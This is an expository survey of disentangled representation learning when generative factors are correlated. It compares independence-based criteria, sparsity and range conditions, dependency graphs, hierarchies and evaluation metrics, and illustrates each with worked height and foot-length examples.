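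### Factors defined by their effects on the data

Matthes and colleagues define factors by their effects on an image, which a generator g produces from the factors. For each factor, they consider which pixels change, and how fast, when the factor changes slightly. These rates of change don't depend on how common a combination of factor values is, so the definition still applies when the correlations change, as long as the same combinations remain possible.

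Their strictest criterion, type D, requires that no pixel respond to two factors. For single-number factors s_i and s_j and every pixel n:

(∂g_n/∂s_i) × (∂g_n/∂s_j) = 0

If height affected only the pixels above the ankle in a set of photographs, and foot length only those below it, a latent for the sum of the two would change pixels in both places, and so would a latent for their difference. Using the sum and difference as latents would therefore break the rule that different latents must affect separate pixels, which height and foot length satisfy. Matthes and colleagues prove that a decoder which reproduces the data and satisfies this rule must recover the true factors, up to reordering them and transforming each one separately. The proof also requires each factor to be irreducible, meaning that it can't be split into parts that act on separate pixels, because the decoder could otherwise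 regroup those parts.

Because real images rarely meet type D, Matthes and colleagues also offer looser criteria, some of which need extra conditions on the generator:

| Criterion | What it requires | Where it fails in images |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| H₂ | The image is a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor | Generally the same cases, except semi-transparent objects whose colours simply add |
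| M | Two factors may share pixels, but neither factor's set contains the other's | An object visible only in its reflection |
| S | The true factors give fewer non-zero rates of change than any mixture | For single-number factors, possible only when they share more than half their pixels |

A small example explains the threshold for type S. Suppose two factors affect 10 pixels each and share 4, so that together they have 20 non-zero rates of change. A latent that mixes them affects 16 pixels, or 12 if its effects cancel on all 4 shared ones. Replacing one factor with this mixture therefore raises the total to at least 22. If the factors shared 6 pixels, the mixture could affect as few as 8 and lower the total to 18, so the sparsest description might be the wrong one.

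Type S is too hard to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a simpler penalty on synthetic data with two, three or five groups of latents. The penalty grows when one observed value depends on two groups. It was a reliable substitute when the groups' effects overlapped a little, but with larger overlaps training was more likely to end in a poor solution. Their image examples treat each object, with its position, shape and colour, as a single factor. An object's colour and position affect many of the same pixels, so these criteria are better suited to separating objects than the properties of one object.

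### When corners matter more than correlation

Dorrell and colleagues ask when a network will separate its factors without any instruction to do so. If s lists the factors and z the activities of the units, which cannot go below zero, the network solves this problem:

minimise: average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)
subject to: z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0

The first term is the energy used by activity, and the second is a penalty on the connections. The constraints require that the units encode the factors linearly and that the factors can be recovered exactly from the units.

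The offsets b_in explain the result. A unit that tracks height, scored as +1 or −1, needs an offset of 1 to stay above zero. Its activity is then 2 or 0, and its average squared activity is 2. The same is true of a unit for foot length, so the total for the pair is 4. A unit for height minus foot length needs an offset of 2, because some short people have long feet. Its activity is 2 for the 80% of people whose feet match their height, 4 for a tenth and 0 for a tenth, so its average squared activity is 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 4.8. For a unit that tracks the sum, the average is 7.2. Either mixed unit alone therefore has a higher average squared activity than the two separate units combined.

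The general theorem makes this comparison for every possible mixture. For two factors centred on zero, each oriented so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, the optimal units separate the factors exactly when

(min of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ × min s₁)² + (w₂ × min s₂)²

for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here cov is the covariance, which equals the correlation of 0.6 in the table. For height minus foot length, the left side is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 and the right side is 2. The condition always holds if the factors are range-independent, so that the data include every corner. Even at a correlation of 0.99, when only one person in 200 has mismatched feet, the difference unit would cost 4.02 and the separate units 4. If nobody has mismatched feet, the difference is always zero and costs nothing. The left side then falls to −2, the condition fails, and the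 optimal units mix height with foot length.

The data can also lack a small piece of a corner without causing mixing. If two uncorrelated factors each run from −1 to 1, their possible values form a square, and the region spanned by the data must enclose the circle that touches all four sides. If the factors are correlated, the region must instead enclose an ellipse that reaches further towards the rare corners.

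Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that the theorem doesn't cover. One network took images with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Its units increasingly mixed region and position as the researchers removed combinations from the corners. Removing the whole diagonal caused no mixing, and correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing than corner cuts that created the same mutual information. Results were similar for a network trained on realistic images.

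Dorrell and colleagues also used the idea to explain two conflicting studies of grid cells, brain cells that track an animal's position. In one study the cells still coded position alone after rewards were introduced, and in the other they mixed position with reward. Position and reward were correlated in both, but only the second study made some combinations impossible. In a simulation, the units stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward sites grew, and mixed only when every room had them. The theory assumes perfect reconstruction. When the researchers allowed some error, the optimal network ignored very rare points, so an extreme combination that is possible but almost never occurs does not keep the units separate. Later work applies similar range conditions to sparse dictionaries.

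### Scoring latents when factors are dependent

A benchmark for correlated factors also needs a score that doesn't punish latents for reflecting the correlation. Almudévar and Ortega derive two from their definition. For a latent Z, a factor Y and the input X:

minimality = I(Z; Y) / I(Z; X)
sufficiency = I(Z; Y) / I(Y; X)

Minimality is the share of a latent's information that concerns its factor. It falls if the latent also encodes another factor or an irrelevant detail such as a shadow. Sufficiency is the share of the available information about a factor that its latent captures. The clean code for height and foot length scores 1 on both measures, but less than 1 on the mutual information gap. The sum of height and foot length has 1.52 bits of entropy, 0.8 of which are about height, so its minimality as a latent for height is 0.53. Height itself has 1 bit of entropy, so the sum's sufficiency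 is 0.8.

Almudévar and Ortega compared scores on artificial data with four factors of five values each. They controlled how strongly the factors depended on one another and how much the latents mixed them. When the factors were as dependent as possible, the mutual information gap, the FactorVAE score and two other older measures never reached their maximum, even for latents that matched the factors one to one, whereas minimality and sufficiency did.

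They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets. Sufficiency predicted how well a simple classifier trained on 1,000 examples could read a factor from one latent, and it did so about equally well at every level of dependence. The older scores became much worse predictors as dependence grew. Minimality was the only score that consistently tracked Suter and colleagues' robustness test. Both new scores require labels for the true factors and sort values into bins, so they can't yet serve as training targets.

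### Factors that never occur apart

Most of these substitutes for independence fail when some combinations of factors never occur. Wang and Jordan give the example of animal photographs in which no rabbit is ever in the sea. They count "rabbit" and "sea" as entangled, because being a rabbit limits the possible backgrounds. But most people would still name the animal and the background separately. Similarly, if the 3D printer cannot make red cubes, shape and colour can still satisfy Suter and colleagues' definition, but they don't have independent support.

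If foot length always matches height, Roth and colleagues' penalty favours the wrong code. With one latent for height and one for foot length, the combination of tall and short-footed is 2 away from the nearest real person. With one latent for size and a second that never changes, the penalty is zero and the reconstructions are just as good. Wang and Jordan accept a similar limit in their method for labelled data, which is meant to keep features that determine a label and discard misleading ones. If a feature that determines the label always occurs with a misleading one, the method captures neither.

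Matthes and colleagues' approach can work with missing corners because it relies on small changes. Suppose foot length always lies within two centimetres of what height predicts. Tall people then never have the shortest feet, so the factors lack independent support. But feet can still be slightly longer or shorter at every height, which is enough to reveal which pixels respond to foot length alone. The guarantee requires the possible combinations to form an open region, in which each factor can move a little in either direction while the others stay fixed. If height determined foot length exactly, the combinations would lie on a line and the guarantee would not apply.

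## The case for representing dependencies between features

Beyazıt and colleagues want the representation to include the relations between features, not just separate correlated ones. They argue that looking only for independent factors has two problems. It misses salient features that result from interactions between other features. It can also find factors that mean nothing to a person, because a deep network can produce independent latents through very complicated mappings.

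The claim that independent latents can still be hard to interpret is well supported. Locatello and colleagues prove that latents can be independent even when each one mixes all the true factors. *Where and What?*, by Zhu, Xu and Tao, accordingly treats interpretability as a separate goal and trains each latent to affect a consistent area of the image. It is harder to establish that a feature that results from others should be represented as a feature of its own, because it may only be a summary of them.

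### Adding a graph to InfoGAN

Beyazıt and colleagues build on InfoGAN. With c for its short code and z for the leftover noise, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, train the generator G and discriminator D on this objective:

min over G, max over D: L_adv(G, D) − λ × I(c; G(c, z))

The first term is the usual adversarial objective for the two networks, and the second rewards mutual information between the code and the image. Calculating that information exactly would require the true probability of every code given an image, so an extra network, Q, is trained to predict the code from the image. The average log-probability that Q assigns to the correct code, plus the code's entropy, is a lower bound on the mutual information, so training maximizes this bound instead. On handwritten digits, with a code that had ten equally likely values, the bound quickly reached its maximum of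 log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The code's values matched the ten digits with an error rate of 5%, although training used no labels.

Chen, Duan and colleagues drew the codes independently and described a digit's identity, angle and stroke thickness as "both independent and salient". But the reward depends only on whether Q can recover the codes. If a generator of images of people set height by c₁ + c₂ and foot length by c₁ − c₂, Q could still recover both codes from the image, and the generator would earn as high a reward as one that controlled each feature with a separate code.

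Beyazıt and colleagues replace this reward with a loss based on a graph:

1. Draw the input codes c and the noise z at random, and generate a batch of images.
2. Have the discriminator condense each image into its own list of codes, c′, as well as judging whether the image is real.
3. Supply a graph whose arrows run from input codes to discriminator codes and, if wanted, from one discriminator code to another. The codes with arrows into c′ᵢ are its parents.
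4. Measure how close each discriminator code is to its parents and to its non-parents.
5. Update both networks so that codes move closer to their parents and further from their non-parents, while the usual contest continues.

The graph is a Bayesian network, which writes a joint distribution as a product of one distribution per variable given its parents. Here each of these is linear and Gaussian:

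c′ᵢ = wᵢ₀ + wᵢ₁pᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₖpᵢₖ + noise

The researchers could have scored each batch by its likelihood under this model, but weights estimated from a single batch are unstable, and the likelihood doesn't punish relations that are absent from the graph. They therefore let the two networks absorb the weights. Since maximising a Gaussian likelihood amounts to minimising squared error, they arrived at a loss based on the mean squared error (MSE), and added a term for non-parents:

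L_str = Σᵢ [ Σ MSE(c′ᵢ, parent) − Σ MSE(c′ᵢ, non-parent) ]

A one-to-one graph has a single arrow from each input code to its own discriminator code and is meant to isolate the features. Adding arrows between discriminator codes is meant to make the features depend on one another.

The loss is cruder than the model behind it. It compares a code with each parent separately and without weights, so the parent terms alone are smallest when the code is the plain average of its parents. They can't capture a product, such as area as height times width. The non-parent terms reward a larger error, so they favour opposition over independence. For two codes with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the mean squared error is 2 − 2ρ, which is 2 when they are uncorrelated and 4 when they move in exactly opposite directions. With two input codes and a one-to-one graph, a discriminator code equal to its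 parent c₁ scores 0 − 2 = −2, while the mixture (c₁ − c₂)/√2 scores 0.59 − 3.41, or about −2.83, which is better. The loss had a small weight in the experiments, between 0.02 and 0.2, and the features were still fairly clean, but the formula doesn't guarantee clean features.

### Digits, faces and shapes

With a one-to-one graph and 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the method found separate codes for thickness and rotation. InfoGAN's thickness code also rotated most digits, and some, such as 5, no longer looked like the same digit. The new method's thickness code also made digits wider as they got thicker, which Beyazıt and colleagues took as a hint that width and thickness are informatively entangled.

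They then trained a model with a graph in which two features feed a third. The first two captured width and thickness, and the third captured a mixture of them. In another model, three features fed a fourth. The first three captured height, width and thickness, and the fourth changed the overall size of the digit.

On 240,000 images of three-dimensional faces, the method used four codes to capture rotation, elevation, lighting and face width. InfoGAN captured three of these features, and its fourth code mixed those three. The gap is smaller than this result suggests, because Beyazıt and colleagues note that InfoGAN can capture all four features across separate models with different settings, and Chen, Duan and colleagues reported a code for each feature in 2016, using five codes.

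The only numerical comparison uses the benchmark of two-dimensional shapes and Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, report the same score for similar models:

| Model | Beyazıt and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 0.820 | 0.82 (modified version) |
| FactorVAE | 0.874 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Structure loss, one-to-one graph | 0.882 | |
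| InfoGAN-CR | | 0.88 |
| InfoGAN-CR, with model selection | | 0.92 |

The lead of 0.008 over FactorVAE is much smaller than the difference between FactorVAE's own scores in the two columns, and Beyazıt and colleagues give no measure of spread between runs. InfoGAN-CR reaches the same level without a graph. It generates pairs of images that share the value of one code and trains a classifier to identify the shared code, so each code has to change the images in a distinctive way. Its score of 0.88 is an average over 50 runs. The model selection in the last row picks the trained model whose codes agree best with those of the other trained models, and doesn't require labels.

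The shapes and faces experiments both used the one-to-one graph, so they are evidence that the loss can isolate features, which advocates of independent or separable factors also want. The shapes benchmark could only test for this, since its factors are independent by construction. The evidence for entangled features consists of the two digit models, which the researchers judged by looking at the images. They also supplied the graphs by hand, so a link between width and thickness in the model reflects their choice and doesn't show that the two are related in handwriting. A useful control would be a graph linking features that are unrelated in the data. If it also produced plausible combined features, the method would be imposing relations on the data. The wider digits in the one-to-one model are better evidence of a real relation because that graph discouraged one, though thicker strokes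 also widen a digit geometrically.

### Is size a new feature?

Suppose size is the average of height, width and thickness, as the parent terms favour. Those three features then determine size, so the effective dimensionality stays at three. A redundant feature can still be useful, like voltage in the circuit that Joshi and colleagues describe. People use the word "size", and a single control that enlarges a digit is more convenient than three that must be moved together.

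But the trained model draws all the input codes independently, so the size code doesn't summarize the others. The model can combine high codes for height, width and thickness with a low code for size. The digit's height in the picture then depends on both the height code and the size code, and can't be read from the height code alone. The model has therefore produced an entangled code, with one factor spread over several latents.

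The direction of the arrows matters too. In a Bayesian network where height and width both point to size, and nothing else connects them, height and width are independent, because sharing an effect doesn't make two causes correlated. A graph of this form therefore can't represent that tall people tend to have long feet. It would need an arrow between height and foot length, or an arrow to each from a common cause.

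*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the shared-parent arrangement. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "wears earrings", and then uses them to make its decision. In the paper's example, three of four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one of four people without earrings. The model represents this dependency with a hidden class, being dressed up, which makes both items more likely. Among dressed-up people, the share with a necklace is the same whether or not they wear earrings.

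The same device reproduces the first table of heights and feet. Suppose half the people have a large build and half a small one. Among those with a large build, 90% are tall and 87.5% have long feet. Among those with a small build, the figures are 10% and 12.5%. Within each build, height and foot length are independent. The share of people who are both tall and long-footed is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4, which matches the table, as do the other three cells. Build is a feature in its own right here, since height and foot length don't determine it exactly. A reader who knows about build can see why height and foot length go together and can predict one when the other is hidden. The table alone doesn't prove that builds exist, because a direct arrow from height to foot length would fit the same numbers.

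### Independence as one structure among several

If a person has to supply the structure, independence is also a choice that someone makes. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, by Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, turns this into a general account. It replaces disentanglement with "decomposition", which has two requirements. The encodings of different examples must overlap by a suitable amount: with too little overlap, the latents become a lookup table in which neighbouring codes have nothing in common, and with too much they carry little information about the data. And the encodings of the whole dataset must match a prior that expresses the structure the user wants. The training objective has a weight for each requirement:

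E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − α × D(q(z), p(z))

Here D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. The weight β mainly controls overlap, and α controls how closely the latents follow the chosen structure.

Mathieu and colleagues call decomposition "inherently subjective" because the right prior depends on what the user wants to do or find. They add that even a user who wants independent latents must still choose among priors. On the two-dimensional shapes, raising β did not improve disentanglement with the standard bell-curve prior, which rotation leaves unchanged. Scores improved when the prior gave each latent a different variance, or heavier tails than a bell curve, even though the latents in both priors were still independent.

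They also tried a prior with four clusters, for points arranged in a pinwheel, and a sparse prior for pictures of clothes. With the clustered prior, raising α always brought the encodings closer to the prior, while too high a β blurred them together. Under the sparse prior, each latent is close to zero about 80% of the time. Trousers, dresses and shirts were encoded by largely different latents. One latent changed the gap between trouser legs, and another changed the sleeves of T-shirts, dresses and coats. The sparse prior treats the latents as independent, but D compared each latent with the prior separately, so this term didn't push them towards joint independence. The learned latents don't look independent either, because a strongly active trouser latent makes it likely that the latents for dresses are close to zero.

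These experiments show that a designer can impose a structure and get intelligible features, but they can't show which structure is right for a dataset. Mathieu and colleagues deliberately leave true factors out of their definition.

### Groups and hierarchies of latents

Full independence and an arbitrary graph are the two extremes. Between them, a designer can sort the latents into groups. Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, use the fact that total correlation splits into two parts:

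TC(all latents) = TC(between groups) + Σ TC(within each group)

Each part has its own weight. If height and foot length are in one group and the photograph's lighting is in another, a user could heavily penalise dependence between the groups and barely penalise the 0.28 bits shared by height and foot length. Setting the weights equal gives the ordinary penalty. Esmaeili and colleagues report that their models could recover combinations of features absent from the training data. But in Lin and colleagues' comparison on the two-dimensional shapes, the method scores 0.63, the same as a plain VAE. That benchmark can't show any benefit from permitting dependence within a group.

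The words "group" and "hierarchy" don't always refer to dependent latents. In the *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (2017), the groups consist of observations, such as several images known to have the same content but different styles. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) places latents at several levels of abstraction but keeps them all independent.

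*Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2021) arranges latents in hierarchies, where the value of one latent determines whether others apply. Its motivating example is diabetes, where some differences between patients probably exist only within one type or subtype. The paper builds an artificial dataset with the same kind of structure, using images of moons, stars and ships. Every shape has a position, but only moons have a phase, only stars have a sharpness of shine and only ships have an angle. Some ships also have a jet, and only the jet has a length, so a flat list of latents would have to assign a jet length even to moons.

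Their method learns the hierarchy from unlabelled data in two stages. The first compresses the images with an ordinary autoencoder, groups neighbouring points that vary in similar directions, and builds a tree by checking which groups enclose others. The second trains an autoencoder whose latents switch on and off according to the tree. This stage uses FactorVAE's shuffling penalty, but shuffles each latent only among the examples in which it is active. Latents therefore have to be independent only within each branch, not across the whole dataset.

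The first stage found the right hierarchy on eight of nine artificial datasets, and on the ninth it generally found 12 of the 14 nodes. The full method separated the factors almost perfectly on six datasets and scored higher than all the flat methods on every one. The most informative test removed parts of the method on one dataset. Adding the ordinary independence penalty to a model that already had the correct hierarchy didn't help, but adding the version restricted to active latents brought its performance close to that of a model trained with the true factors as labels. Unlike the digit experiments, this test showed a measured gain from representing a dependence that exists in the data.

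Ross and Doshi-Velez also explain why such a description can be shorter. Suppose an eighth of the examples need eight numbers and the rest need one. With 32 bits per number, a flat code needs 256 bits for every example. A hierarchical code needs 32 × (1/8 × 8 + 7/8 × 1) + 1 = 61 bits on average, where the extra bit records which kind of example it is. A reader also sees fewer latents at a time. Barlow's search for short codes led him to favour independence, but in this example the shorter code uses latents that depend on one another.

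Sometimes more than one hierarchy fits the same data. Moon phase, shine and angle could share a single latent whose meaning changes with the shape, and position could have a separate latent for each shape. Ross and Doshi-Velez's main score does not distinguish between these versions, though a person might find one much easier to read. They also call independence within each branch a major assumption. Height and foot length would violate it unless some category, such as build, accounted for their correlation.

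### Learning the graph from data

Beyazıt and colleagues left the learning of the graph to future work, but other researchers had already begun. *Learning Latent Superstructures in Variational Autoencoders for Deep Multidimensional Clustering* (2018) learns a tree of discrete variables above the latents, each of which can sort the data in a different way. He, Gong and colleagues, in *Variational Latent Dependency Learning*, start with a network that includes every possible arrow between latents in a fixed order, and give each arrow a gate that training can open or close. The prior then becomes

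p(z) = Π p(z_m | parents of z_m)

Five latents allow ten possible arrows, each present or absent, which gives 1,024 possible graphs. A model with all ten arrows could in principle learn to ignore the ones it doesn't need, but He et al. found that training often settles on poor solutions and that removing whole arrows helps. *Variational Autoencoders with Jointly Optimized Latent Dependency Structure* reports a better fit to images of digits, handwritten characters and small photographs, but a better fit doesn't show that a person can interpret the graph.

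*Learning Structured Latent Factors from Dependent Data* (2020) also learns the arrows by gradient descent, alternately updating the graph and the rest of the model. *SIReN-VAE* (Mouton and Kroon, 2022) instead lets users specify any Bayesian network, which it builds into both the prior and the encoder. Mouton and Kroon found this promising when data are scarce, which is when outside knowledge is most useful. The arrows in all these models describe statistical dependence, and recovering causes takes further assumptions.

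A learned graph between unnamed latents is hard to use because a reader must first work out what each latent means. Concept bottleneck models avoid this by starting from named concepts. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a method that learns a graph among these concepts during training. It reports better predictions than models that ignore the relations, including after a person corrects some of the concepts. But people have to choose the concepts in advance, so the method can't discover unnamed features, which Beyazıt and colleagues hoped to do.

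Sparse autoencoders provide many more features to connect. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) learns a graph of relations between individual features in language models, on the grounds that earlier work arranged features by how broad they are but did not specify lasting relations between particular features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) studies vision models, which process an image as a grid of patches. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each patch separately, although neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object. The paper instead uses a prior in which the codes of different patches depend on one another, with one component that varies smoothly across the image and another that captures local departures from that smooth pattern.

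## What independence methods learn from correlated data

Height and foot length are correlated in people, so no code can have independent latents and also match one latent to each of these factors. If a designer wants both and trains on photographs of people with the usual independent prior, the trained model will lack either the independence or the match.

### Overall size and disproportion

Suppose that height and foot length follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8. We measure each from its average in units of its own spread, so both have a variance of 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

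size = (height + foot length) / √2
disproportion = (height − foot length) / √2

Suppose height and foot length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Overall size is their sum divided by √2. Disproportion is height minus foot length, divided by √2, so it is high for people with small feet for their height. Size has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, and disproportion has a variance of (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and under a joint bell curve, uncorrelated quantities are also independent. A method that looks for independent latents can therefore return size and disproportion.

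Another independent pair is height itself and the part of foot length that height doesn't predict, (foot length − 0.8 × height)/0.6. Rotating any independent pair of latents that each have a variance of 1 gives another independent pair. But height and foot length can never be such a pair, because they are correlated and rescaling them doesn't change that.

Size and disproportion seem a reasonable way to describe people, as do height and foot length, since "big" is as ordinary a word as "tall". But size and disproportion depend on the population, because they use its spreads as units. If heights became more varied, a person's size score would change even though their body and their height in centimetres stayed the same. The choice is easier for object size and viewing angle, which Träuble and colleagues correlated in pictures of three-dimensional shapes. The independent axes there mean something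 like "large and turned far round" and "large for its angle", which few people would choose as descriptions. Bodies and shapes could have exactly the same correlation, so statistics alone can't determine which pair is salient.

### Why a perfect fit requires mixed latents

Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues applies when a model has a fixed prior in which the latents are independent, the true factors are not independent, and some smooth, reversible map turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. The model can then match the data distribution exactly if and only if its latents are entangled with respect to the true factors.

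If each latent depended on a single factor, independent latents would mean independent factors, which contradicts the assumption. A disentangled model therefore can't fit perfectly, but the map in the assumption provides an entangled code that can.

In the bell-curve example, 80% of people are above average in both height and foot length or below average in both. A model with one latent for each factor and an independent prior would generate such people only 50% of the time. The proof uses the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies to measure this misfit. For a disentangled model, the divergence is at least the total correlation of the factors, which here is −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits per example.

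Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers independent factors, for which clean and entangled codes can fit the data equally well. When factors are correlated, the clean code fits worse, so Träuble and colleagues warn that methods which maximise fit may be biased against disentanglement. The bias depends on how strong the correlation is. For normally distributed factors, the misfit of a clean code falls from 0.74 bits at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.16 at 0.45 and 0.03 at 0.2, which other influences on training could easily outweigh.

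The proposition doesn't determine which entangled code a model will learn. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove that with the standard bell-curve prior, rotating the latents doesn't change a model's ideal fit. In practice, a VAE's encoder adds separate noise to each latent, which favours rotations where the latents have perpendicular effects on the image, much as principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

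Their argument applies to the example if we assume that height and foot length affect the picture equally strongly and in separate places. In the code with height and the unpredicted part of foot length, raising the first latent by 1 raises height by 1 and foot length by 0.8, while raising the second by 1 raises foot length by 0.6. The squared effects are 1.64 and 0.36, compared with 1.8 and 0.2 for size and disproportion. When noise is divided between the latents in the best way, the reconstruction error it causes is proportional to the square root of the product of a code's two squared effects. This square root is 0.77 for the first code and 0.60 for size and disproportion, so size and disproportion give a better reconstruction for the same total penalty. Height and foot length also have perpendicular effects, but the independent prior penalizes their correlation.

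### The 2021 study

In the 2021 version of their paper, Träuble and colleagues tested how far real training follows this theory. They trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without labels or other supervision. The unsupervised models used the same six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. The researchers correlated one pair of factors at a time by sampling training images with probability

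p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They used values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, as shares of the factor's range, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.45 and 0.2. They also trained models on uncorrelated data.

To measure how thoroughly a model mixed two particular factors, they trained a classifier to predict each factor from the latents and recorded how much it relied on each latent. They then drew a link between every factor and every latent, weighted by this reliance, and removed the links from weakest to strongest. The pairwise entanglement score is the threshold at which two factors stop being connected through shared latents, so a higher score means more mixing. These are the averages over all six methods:

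| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| 2D shapes: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the models still largely separated weakly correlated factors but mixed strongly correlated ones. The effect looks much smaller on the other two datasets, perhaps partly because these methods separate factors poorly there even without correlation, so there is less separation to lose. The choice of measure also matters. With a score based on mutual information, the correlated pair of two-dimensional factors rose from 0.14 to 0.34.

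All six methods showed the effect on the three-dimensional shapes. FactorVAE, which directly penalises dependence between latents, had the lowest score without correlation (0.03) and the highest at σ = 0.2 (0.48). One would expect this if FactorVAE succeeded on the usual benchmarks partly because their factors are independent.

The mixtures also had the predicted form. In strongly correlated data, one latent usually followed the main line of the correlation, along which object size and viewing angle increased together, and another followed the direction across it. Most standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, probably because they average over all the factors and most pairs were uncorrelated. When the researchers scored only the two correlated factors, one measure, DCI, tracked the mixing. DCI measures whether each latent is useful for predicting only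 one factor.

The mixing made predictions from the latents less fair. Träuble and colleagues treated one of the correlated factors as a protected attribute, such as sex, and used the latents to predict the other. Fairness fell as the correlation in the training data grew stronger, by a measure based on how much predictions differ with the protected attribute.

But entangled latents don't necessarily lose information. The researchers took the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on three-dimensional shapes with the strongest correlation, and gave it images with combinations of size and angle absent from the training data. The model reconstructed them correctly. Its codes for familiar combinations formed a slanted grid, and its codes for the new combinations extended that grid as expected. In the bell-curve example, a person two units above average in height and two units below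 in foot length has a size of 0 and a disproportion 6.3 times its usual spread. The code can represent this person if the decoder still works at such an extreme value. The reconstruction test used only one model, though the researchers found similar grids in four others.

### Repair with labels or paired examples

Since the mixed latents still contain both factors, a few labels can be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues did this after training:

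1. Label a small set of images with the values of the two correlated factors.
2. Use the labels to find the two latents that matter most for predicting these factors.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the factors from the two latents.
4. Replace the latents with the predictions.

In the bell-curve example, with size and disproportion rescaled to a variance of 1, the regression would give height = 0.95 × size + 0.32 × disproportion and foot length = 0.95 × size − 0.32 × disproportion. On the three-dimensional shapes, 100 labels lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

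The linear repair fails if more than two latents are mixed, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. In such cases, a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels helped to varying degrees. It lowered the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The researchers sampled the labelled images for this test without the correlation, so the labelled images also showed which combinations were possible.

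The other repair trains on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without labels saying which. The method finds the latents whose codes differ most between the two images and averages the rest, so that properties the images share get the same code. Two pictures of people with the same height but different foot lengths would differ in both latents if the code used size and disproportion, but only in the foot-length latent if it used height and foot length.

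The pairs worked even though they preserved the correlation. When one of the correlated factors changed, the researchers drew its new value from those likely given the other factor, so the change was often small. Models trained this way often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength, and their predictions were much fairer. The method kept the β-VAE's independent prior, so the pairs were informative enough to overcome the prior's tendency to produce mixed latents. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which the researchers had intervened to set one factor, gave similar results.

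Pairs aren't always available. Neighbouring frames of a video may provide them, but nobody can photograph the same person with a different age or sex and everything else unchanged.

### What each view can claim

Those who favour independent factors can argue that the models did much of what they were trained to do. The main mixtures were close to uncorrelated axes, the one model tested on new combinations could still represent them, and weakly correlated factors stayed mostly separate. But the study doesn't support the claim that independence finds the properties people would name, because the models learned mixtures such as "large and turned far round", which nobody set out to find.

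The study better supports the case for separable factors. The repairs using labels and pairs recovered the factors even though these were correlated in the training data, and the repaired latents are correlated whenever the factors are. However, both repairs used information about the factors from outside the images. The study therefore shows that correlated factors can have separate latents, but not how to find those latents in unlabelled data.

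The bell-curve example is relevant to those who want explicit dependencies, because the independent code puts the correlation in the decoder. There, size raises height and foot length by 0.95 each, and disproportion raises one and lowers the other by 0.32. The resulting correlation is 0.95² − 0.32² = 0.8, but a reader couldn't tell this from the independent latents alone. Plotting the repaired latents against each other would reveal it. The study didn't test whether a graph of the relationship would help a reader further.

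### Later tests

In Roth and colleagues' experiments at σ = 0.1, the effect also depended on the number of correlated pairs. On the three-dimensional shapes, one pair hardly changed the β-VAE's median DCI score, and the large drop with three pairs began with the second, which lowered the score to 55.6 out of 100. On two-dimensional shapes, a single pair lowered it from 32.2 to 9.5. When the researchers added their penalty on missing combinations to the β-VAE and tuned both penalties on the robot-arm pictures, the best weight for the β-VAE's own penalty was zero, even when the factors were uncorrelated. The β-VAE's penalty also removes information about the image, so this result isn't evidence about independence alone.

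The mean correlation coefficient, another common score, pairs each factor with one latent and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that this score approaches 1 for an entangled code as the factors become more strongly correlated, so it can hide the entanglement. For example, a latent for height plus half of foot length has a correlation of 0.89 with height when the two factors are uncorrelated, but 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8, even though the mixture is the same. DCI has the opposite fault in the paper's tests, falling close to zero for almost any linear mixture, so it can't distinguish a code that mixes the factors from one that has lost them.

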